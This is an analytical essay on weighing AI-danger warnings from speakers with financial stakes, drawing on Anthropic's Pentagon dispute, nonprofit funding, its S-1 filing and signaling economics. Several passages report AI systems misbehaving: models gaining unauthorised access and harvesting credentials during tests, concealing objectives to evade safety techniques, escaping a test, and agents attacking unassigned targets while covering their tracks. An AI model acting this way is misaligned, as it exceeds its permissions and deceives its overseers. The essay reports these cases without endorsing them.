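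A company can support regulation in general but oppose the version that would bind it, so its lobbying is worth checking. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Amodei's call for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with Anthropic's lobbying against the testing and auditing that California proposed. It also contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later view that AGI would change the world much less than people think. The entries are short and omit the companies' reasons. A firm might sincerely want audits and think a particular bill is badly written, so the entries justify further research but don't prove bad faith.

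### What the Pentagon dispute cost

Anthropic's best-documented loss came from a dispute with the US military. Its contracts barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), told his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion. After the declaration, defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026).

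Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court what they stood to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* collects their statements:

- The head of public sector expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts.
- The chief commercial officer said that a partner had switched to a rival's model for a government project, ending hopes of more than $100 million in revenue. One financial technology customer had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble.
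- The chief financial officer said that the government's actions could reduce revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

Of these figures, the halved contract was a loss that had already happened, while the billions were a projection by a company that was asking a judge to act quickly and so had reason to describe the harm as large. Outside court the company sounded calmer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that Amodei said the law was narrow enough to leave unrelated business alone, and a report carried by LightSource says Anthropic told its commercial customers they were unaffected. Each message suited its audience, though the two are compatible, since the financial officer's estimate allowed for customers who read the order more broadly than the law required.

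The certain losses look small relative to the company's size. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so $150 million is roughly 0.2% of it. A loss of several billion would be a few per cent. Growth did slow sharply in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's. The accounts don't show how much of the slowdown came from that and how much from the dispute.

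The dispute also brought in customers. According to LightSource's report, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Free downloads are worth much less than government contracts, but they still count as a gain.

The legal outcome is still open. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government and wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, reasoning that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable in military operations. ABC News, in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), reports that Lin's ruling remains in effect. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear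 the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors the fight could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ends.

It isn't clear that danger claims caused any of these losses. Amodei had warned about extinction for years without losing a Pentagon contract over it, and the dispute began with a refusal to permit certain uses. That refusal rested partly on a danger claim, because one of Amodei's stated reasons was that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The losses are therefore good evidence that a lab can suffer for enforcing a limit, but little evidence of what it would lose by describing catastrophes in an essay.

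### Who pays the nonprofits

Nonprofits that warn about AI have no shareholders, but they depend on donors to pay their staff. For years the largest funder of AI safety work has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. Another large donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also helped found the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, which builds AI, in its first big funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led.

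That doesn't show how much of the field's money comes from lab shareholders. US charities don't have to publish their donors' names, and a donor with Anthropic shares may be giving away money made elsewhere, as Moskovitz did with his Facebook fortune. Some groups have different patrons. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

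Anthropic's share sale could make lab shares far more important. Canelakes describes three sources of money. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company adds up to three shares for every one they give. The fund, the employee pledges and the company's match came to about $144 billion at that day's price. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the sale price. However, the S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the founders keep their word, they will still have about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

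Little of this money has reached anyone yet. The fund hasn't announced a timetable, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Not all of the money is meant for AI safety, either. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that nonprofits hope to direct some of it to causes from global health to animal welfare. But if AI safety groups received 1% of the $144 billion, that would be about 150 times what the Center for AI Safety got from Open Philanthropy in those two years.

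A group that hopes for a grant has a reason to be polite about Anthropic even before it receives any money. It also has a reason to want the share price to stay high, because the gifts are in shares. The pledges lost $12 billion in value in the two sessions after the first day of trading. A warning that led governments to halt frontier AI would shrink the fund that might pay for more warnings.

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, thinks the money pushes the other way. He says there is a "Doomer Industrial Complex", in which a few rich donors, many connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), fund a network of groups that spread fear and press for regulation. When TechCrunch asked about such attacks in October 2025, Brendan Steinhauser, who ran the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI,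 said Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing and people wanted to hold AI companies accountable.

Sacks is right that a small number of donors supply much of the money, which is a good reason not to count 20 groups with one funder as 20 independent sources. But this doesn't show that the donors bought the opinion, since people also give money to causes they already believe in. Steinhauser's answer has a similar weakness, because it addresses Sacks's motives and leaves the funding unexplained. Publishing a list of donors, with the amounts they gave and any AI shares they held, would have been more useful.

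### What sceptics stand to gain

Sacks's own investments deserve the same attention. The New York Times, in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in AI-linked companies that his policies could help. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules for government employees. The count doesn't give the size of each stake, and many companies now describe themselves as AI companies. But someone with hundreds of such holdings benefits if the public and Congress decide the danger is imaginary.

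Andreessen is in a similar position. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI and many other AI companies. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The fund had more than $100 million, which is more than twice what Anthropic gave Public First Action in 2026.

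Companies can also gain from arguing that the danger lies somewhere else. After a July 2026 report criticised AI companies' safety practices, the French developer Mistral said that the approach penalised open-source work like its own. It also warned of the risk that a few companies would decide behind closed doors what was safe for everybody, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral's customers can download and modify its models, so rules that require a developer to keep control of a model would hurt Mistral more than they would hurt Anthropic. Mistral's concern about concentrated power may still be sound.

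Not every sceptic has investments like these. Marcus, a retired professor, writes books and a newsletter, so he gains from attracting readers rather than from AI shares. Sceptical writers get attention by disputing claims, as alarmed writers do by making them. Investors don't always prefer reassurance, either. An investor in AI companies wants people to believe that the technology is powerful but won't provoke a ban, and may stress whichever belief fewer people hold.

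Labs also reassure people when they benefit from it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 filing as trying to make the company sound normal by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The filing was written for people deciding whether to buy shares, many of whom would not welcome a promise to stop work. Mowshowitz has followed the company for years and expected more candour, so another reader might find the filing's warnings strong enough.

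### Reasons to keep quiet

If we consider only who gains by speaking, we miss the warnings that people withheld. The clearest evidence that money can keep people silent comes from OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

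OpenAI backed down within days. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and the company released most former employees from the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a right to warn the public. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But while the terms were in force, former staff who had signed them could praise OpenAI publicly but not criticize it, which skewed the public record in the company's favor.

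Anthropic had used such terms too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company had never tied them to vested shares, and told people who had signed that they could say so. The post calls part of that account a lie. Both sides accept that some former employees had agreed not to criticise the company.

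Ordinary share ownership can have a milder version of the same effect. Most holders of Anthropic shares can't sell for up to 180 days after the November sale, and the founders must wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. Until then, an employee who publishes an alarming finding may lower the value of shares they can't yet sell or have promised to charity. Outside shareholders have less power at Anthropic than at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' own company has 50.1% of the shareholder votes on most matters, and the law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against its stated public purpose. Even so, critics interviewed for McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said that going public would test the company's commitment to safety.

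Promises can also make a company reluctant to find danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing and releasing powerful models, once committed it to slow or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever its rivals did. While that promise stood, a finding of serious danger could have halted the company's main business. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. It now has less to lose by announcing a danger, but it is also obliged to do less in response.

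Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that had long thought Anthropic too focused on distant catastrophes, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Khlaaf's explanation is about Anthropic's motives, but this cycle is driven by competition and would affect even a company whose leaders had meant the original promise.

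By November some former allies had publicly turned against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared online the day before the company's shares began trading, states that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape control. They also accuse it of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

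An Anthropic spokesperson, replying to its safety critics in general, told Nolan that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Amodei had made the argument more fully in his October reply to Calvin, writing that a careful company raises standards across the industry and can do so far more effectively at the frontier. Anthropic doesn't really deny that it is trying to stay ahead. The dispute is over whether a careful leader makes its rivals more careful or only makes everyone go faster. The number and fame of the signatories can't settle that.

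By attacking Anthropic in the statement, the Center for AI Safety probably gave up some chance of receiving money from the company's staff and founders, who are about to give away enormous sums. Its possible gains include publicity and the goodwill of donors who distrust Anthropic. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Other signatories include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Both could benefit if engineers or customers left Anthropic. But many more signatories are mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers with no obvious stake. The center wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" the coalition, but in its newsletter it said that it led the statement, which is the more useful account for tracing interests.

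### Common mistakes

People who distrust a speaker tend to count only the gains. Someone who thinks Anthropic picked its fight with the Pentagon for publicity can point to the app chart of February 28, which shows a real gain. But they also have to count the cancelled contracts and the months in court, and explain how Amodei could have known in advance that the downloads would outweigh those losses. Admirers make the opposite mistake when they cite the lawsuit as pure sacrifice and ignore the downloads. Effects that nobody can measure, such as the trust of officials or recruits, should be listed as unknown, because leaving them out treats them as zero.

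Readers just as often examine one side's interests and take the other side's word. A reader who examines Moskovitz's financial interests but not Sacks's, or the reverse, will find a conflict of interest where they expected one. Academic critics have interests to examine too. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how in 2023 entrepreneurs, academics and civil society organisations found that they had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI to get funding. A professor who calls the danger hype may have applied to the same foundation as one who calls it urgent.

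## Decide how much weight an interested warning deserves

Anyone who profits from a warning has a reason to give it whether or not the danger is real, so their warning is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain. How much weaker depends on how often this speaker would warn if the danger were real and how often if it weren't. If they would warn more often when the danger is real, the warning is still evidence of danger. If they would warn equally often either way, it gives the listener no reason to change their mind. But an incentive to warn doesn't turn a warning into evidence of safety. It would be evidence of safety only if the speaker warned about safe systems more often than about dangerous ones, and it is hard to see who would profit from doing that.

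### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for a real speaker. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 new AI models are dangerous in some specified way. A disinterested speaker warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so a model this speaker warns about has an 18 in 26 (about 69%) chance of being dangerous.

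An interested speaker also warns about 90% of the dangerous models but, because they gain from alarm, warns about 60% of the safe ones too. That makes 18 correct warnings and 48 false ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is only about 27%. This speaker's silence is more informative than their warnings. They stay silent about 2 dangerous models and 32 safe ones, so the chance of danger after silence falls to about 6%.

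Suppose independent testers then examine a model that the interested speaker has warned about. Their test confirms danger in 80% of dangerous models and, wrongly, in 10% of safe ones. The sum is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two rates:

0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.1) = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance. The warning multiplied the odds by 1.5 and the test by 8. A positive test without the warning would have raised the chance to 67%, so the warning was mainly useful for suggesting which model to test.

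Multiplying like this is valid only if the testers' mistakes are independent of the speaker's. Testers who rely on the speaker's data deserve a smaller multiplier. Independence also matters when several interested speakers give the same warning. Two who had judged the model separately would raise the chance to 36%, but if the second is repeating the first, it stays at 27%.

A speaker paid to reassure has the opposite bias. Suppose this speaker calls 90% of the safe models safe, but also 60% of the dangerous ones, and warns about the rest. A reassurance then lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 14%, while one from a disinterested speaker would lower it to about 3%. A warning from this speaker raises the chance to 50%, nearly twice the level after a warning from someone paid to alarm. If the speaker had so much to lose from false alarms that they warned about only 2% of safe models, a warning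 would raise it to 83%.

| Speaker | Statement | Chance of danger | After a test that finds danger | After a test that finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | Warns | 69% | 95% | 33% |
| Disinterested | Reassures | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Paid to alarm | Warns | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Paid to alarm | Stays silent | 6% | 33% | 1% |
| Paid to reassure | Reassures | 14% | 57% | 4% |
| Paid to reassure | Warns | 50% | 89% | 18% |

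The 60% is hard to estimate in practice, and the result depends heavily on it. If the interested speaker warned about 30% of safe models, a warning would raise the chance of danger to 43%. If the speaker warned about 80% of them, it would raise the chance to only 22%. The speaker's record gives some idea of the rate. The public learns very little from another warning by a lab that has called every one of its models dangerous, and more from a lab that has sometimes said a model was fine, because that lab does not warn automatically.

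### When a speaker with a stake can still inform

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false. Most predictions about AI come close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still inform. In its model, a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The more similar their preferences, the more the message can convey. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both people want the same decision in every case, the speaker can reveal everything, but if one person's gain is always the other's loss, the message conveys nothing.

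In between, the public can believe the speaker only when the speaker is vague. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants to respond in proportion. The lab would like the response to be 0.1 higher than the facts justify. It can't credibly report an exact number, because it would add 0.1, the public would learn to subtract 0.1, and the lab would then add more. But it can credibly say "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The public then assumes the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A lab whose model is at 0.1 wants a response of 0.2, so it says "low", because 0.15 is much closer to what it wants than 0.65. If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public couldn't believe even these two words.

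A lab that wants to look powerful without provoking a ban has some reason to save its strongest language for its most dangerous models. A speaker who gains from every increase in alarm has no such reason, so listeners can learn nothing from that speaker's warnings alone.

People usually have some reason not to lie, though. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions penalties for people who are caught, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a plain dislike of lying. In Kartik's model almost everyone still exaggerates. A familiar example is the brokerage analyst who recommends a share too warmly because the firm does business with the company that issued it. Listeners allow for the exaggeration, so they discount honest statements too and conclude that the truth is milder than it is.

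Exaggeration also has a limit, so at the top of Kartik's scale, speakers with quite different information all send the strongest messages available. If AI warnings work the same way, the word "extinction" will do little to help an audience distinguish a speaker with alarming evidence from one with a vague worry, and a narrower claim about a particular model will help more.

An action can persuade where words can't, but only if it wouldn't be worth taking for someone whose claim is false. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell applicants worth 2 from applicants worth 1. An amount of education y costs the better applicants y/2 in money and effort, and costs the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The weaker applicants won't get the required education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the better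 ones will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

Education works as a signal in Spence's example because it costs weaker applicants more. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however high the cost. So a costly signal of danger has to be an act that would cost too much for a speaker who didn't believe the warning. A lab that delays a model it calls dangerous loses sales whether or not it is bluffing. But a lab that expects an accident also expects to avoid one by waiting, so the delay costs it less overall than it would cost a bluffing lab. If the lab didn't yet have the computers to serve customers anyway, the delay would cost it little in either case and isn't evidence that it believes the warning. A bigger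 sacrifice isn't always better evidence either. In Spence's example, an education requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than a requirement of 1.1.

Silence can also be revealing. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. Suppose ten labs have models with danger scores from 1 to 10, one lab at each score, and each can publish its true score or nothing. If they all kept quiet, the public would assume the average, 5.5. The labs with scores of 1 to 5 would therefore publish, which would raise the average among the silent labs to 8. The labs with scores of 6 and 7 would then publish too, and so on until only the lab with a score of 10 was silent and the public could infer its score.

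Milgrom's argument holds only if speakers can't lie, disclosure does no harm, and listeners can tell when something is missing. With AI companies, the last two conditions often aren't met. A lab may withhold a result because it would help a rival or an attacker. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, adds that silence can partly hide bad news if the speaker may have had nothing to disclose. A lab that publishes no results on biological weapons may have alarming results, or it may never have run the tests. Asking directly whether it ran them makes the silence easier to interpret. Readers of METR's assessment could at least see that Anthropic had redacted evidence, though they couldn't tell whether it was alarming or just useful to competitors.

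Whether a test result is bad news depends on the speaker's business. A company selling a model would rather not publish a test that the model failed, while a safety vendor may be just as reluctant to publish one that every model passed.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the S-1 for its share sale, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

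The length of a filing's risk section is a poor measure of danger. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone considers a threat to human survival. Meta's filing dates from 2012, and risk sections have generally grown since then. Many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover ordinary business problems such as keeping key staff, paying for computing and facing local opposition to data centres.

US securities law explains much of the rest. A company selling shares must describe the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts weigh its probability together with its magnitude, so a small chance of an enormous loss can qualify.

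Securities law penalizes a company more for leaving out a danger than for overstating one. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the company's registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or left out a material fact that the law required. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it took care. So if Anthropic had omitted a serious danger and its shares had fallen when the danger came to light, it could have owed its investors a great deal of money. But if it warns of a disaster that never comes, its shareholders will normally have no loss to sue over.

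Warnings can also protect the optimistic parts of the document. In 1995 Congress gave companies a safe harbour for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings. A company going public has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can stop a hopeful forecast from being misleading. The rules limit padding somewhat by discouraging generic risks and requiring a summary if the risk section runs past 15 pages, and in 1976 the Supreme Court worried about burying shareholders in trivial information. Even so, a cautious lawyer will usually include a doubtful risk.

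The law is much stricter about past events. A company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such claims, under a related law, against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. A company therefore takes little legal risk by adding a hypothetical danger, but it does take a real risk if it misstates what its products have done.

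That difference matters for reading the S-1. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence about existential risk, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic asserts only that some people have this concern, and only about "sufficiently advanced" systems that lack proper safeguards. The sentence would be true even if no Anthropic executive shared the concern. Amodei has said much more in public. According to Nolan, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

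Some of Anthropic's researchers had also talked publicly about extinction, and an investor who lost money could have quoted them in court. The company's lawyers therefore had good reason to include the sentence whether or not the board believed it. Suppose 95% of boards that believed the sentence would have approved it, and 90% of boards that didn't. Reading it should then multiply your odds that the board believed it by less than 1.06.

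The statements about Anthropic's own models deserve more weight. The company disclosed that four of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic made these admissions while trying to sell shares, and it would face legal trouble if they were false. It added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but this reassurance comes from an interested speaker, and its value depends on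 how hard the company looked.

### Critics of the filing and the case for taking it seriously

The most common complaint about the warning is that it is a legal formality, but a legal duty to disclose a risk doesn't make the risk any less real. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) attributes the warning to the law, which requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that everyone else learns little from it and wants a second, public statement of risk. Both are right that the section serves investors.

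Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which leaves unclear who holds the concern. He also points out that the company commits to little. Apart from letting evaluators work inside the company, it will adopt its proposals for "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does, and its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. The warning is not binding, so a shareholder couldn't use it to make Anthropic stop training a model. Legally, a risk factor mainly moves risk from the company to the buyer, because a shareholder would find it harder to sue over a danger that the company had described in advance.

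Other critics dislike the business language. Before the S-1 appeared, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was largely right, although the company also used the word "existential". For example, Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and listed the consequences as safety incidents, government intervention, reputational harm and damage to its business. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) mocks passages like this as euphemism. The wording is strange, but it is weak evidence that the company cares only about money, because a risk section exists to tell investors how they could lose theirs.

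Anthropic could have made its S-1 much vaguer if it had wanted only the protection of boilerplate. Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" and writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes when listing its shares. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and that it might not notice a large acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On November 10 it amended the filing to declare that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

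SpaceX was subject to the same law but used less than half as many pages as Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against the view that lawyers alone explain Anthropic's warnings, because the two companies have different businesses and Anthropic's staff had made more public statements for its lawyers to worry about.

The filing's warnings, like the delayed release of Claude Mythos, could both help and hurt Anthropic commercially. Ortutay writes that the enormous risk of AI, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and the founders told investors that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A reader who doesn't know whether the warnings helped or hurt more can't tell whether Anthropic had a commercial incentive to alarm or to reassure. In the worked example, the direction of the incentive made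 the difference between 27% and 50%.

Investors could have taken the existential warning seriously and still gone on to buy $81 billion of shares, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. They presumably did consider the risk of a cyberattack traced to Claude, which would hurt Anthropic far more than most companies.

Because the law makes omission so risky, leaving the sentence out of Anthropic's S-1 would have been more informative than including it. If another frontier lab whose leaders have talked about extinction goes public and its S-1 doesn't mention the subject, readers will have reason to ask whether those leaders meant what they said, or whether the lab's lawyers decided that no reasonable investor would care.

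## Test whether the warning is marketing

A lab can profit from talk of danger without profit being the reason for the talk, though many people who learn of the profit conclude that it is. In September 2026 the heads of competing labs warned about their own technology within days of each other. Critics offered several explanations of the warnings as marketing, and each needs different evidence.

### The warnings of September 2026

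Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes a swarm of about 700 AI agents that tried to cover their tracks. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He called for a pause and described the pursuit of superintelligence as "gambling with our lives".

A few days later came an essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face attack, agents had gone after targets that nobody had told them to attack. His plan had three steps:

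1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman wrote on X that AI could go "very badly". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, pointed to his 2014 post calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The pause could have been a real sacrifice or an ordinary gap between training runs. Outsiders would need to know its dates and cause to tell which.

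President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks again blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump's explanation doesn't fit Amodei well. Someone who wanted to help China would presumably want to sell it advanced chips, but Amodei has long asked for tighter export controls on them. A slowdown that bound only American labs might still help China, whatever its supporters intended. Trump also has an interest at stake, since AI has been a major driver of recent economic growth.

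### What each marketing explanation predicts

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes three stories that critics tell. In the advertising story, AI that is smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for office work. In the distraction story, newspaper coverage of extinction takes space away from plagiarism and water use. The third story, which Alexander considers the most popular, is regulatory capture, where rules serve the regulated firms rather than the public. In this story, governments might let only a few large companies build AI if it is dangerous enough.

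| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings come before share sales and launches, and make investors or customers keener | Investors and customers ignore or dislike the warnings |
| Distraction | People who hear about extinction pay less attention to present harms, and labs avoid mentioning those harms | Concern about present harms holds steady, and labs bring them up |
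| Favourable rules | Labs ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves, and fight the rest | Labs support rules that would cost them the most |

A lab could have one of these motives without the others, so evidence about lobbying does little to show whether frightening essays sell shares. None of the predictions is about what the speaker believes, although much of the argument in September was about that.

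### What the speakers believe

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false" and gives three arguments. Experts who don't work for big AI companies are just as concerned as those who do. The company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. And if the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander supports the first argument with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers recruited respondents for an earlier round of the same survey. They collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offering $50 for taking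 part, and got 2,778 responses, or 15%.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three also covered any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the researchers had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
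| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers are also inconsistent. Researchers asked only about extinction through loss of control gave higher figures than those asked about extinction from AI by any route, which can't be less likely. Wording also affected the answers when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The even-odds date was 34 years away with one phrasing and 17 with another. The 5% shows that many people in the field won't rule the danger out, but it isn't a measurement of that danger.

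The survey could be biased because worried researchers might have been more willing to answer, and because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, paid for it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to both points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question got to the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace also writes that money for such work has been easy to find, so she had little reason to please any funder. Readers have to trust her about the funding, but enthusiasm for the subject can't easily explain the answers of people who had barely considered it.

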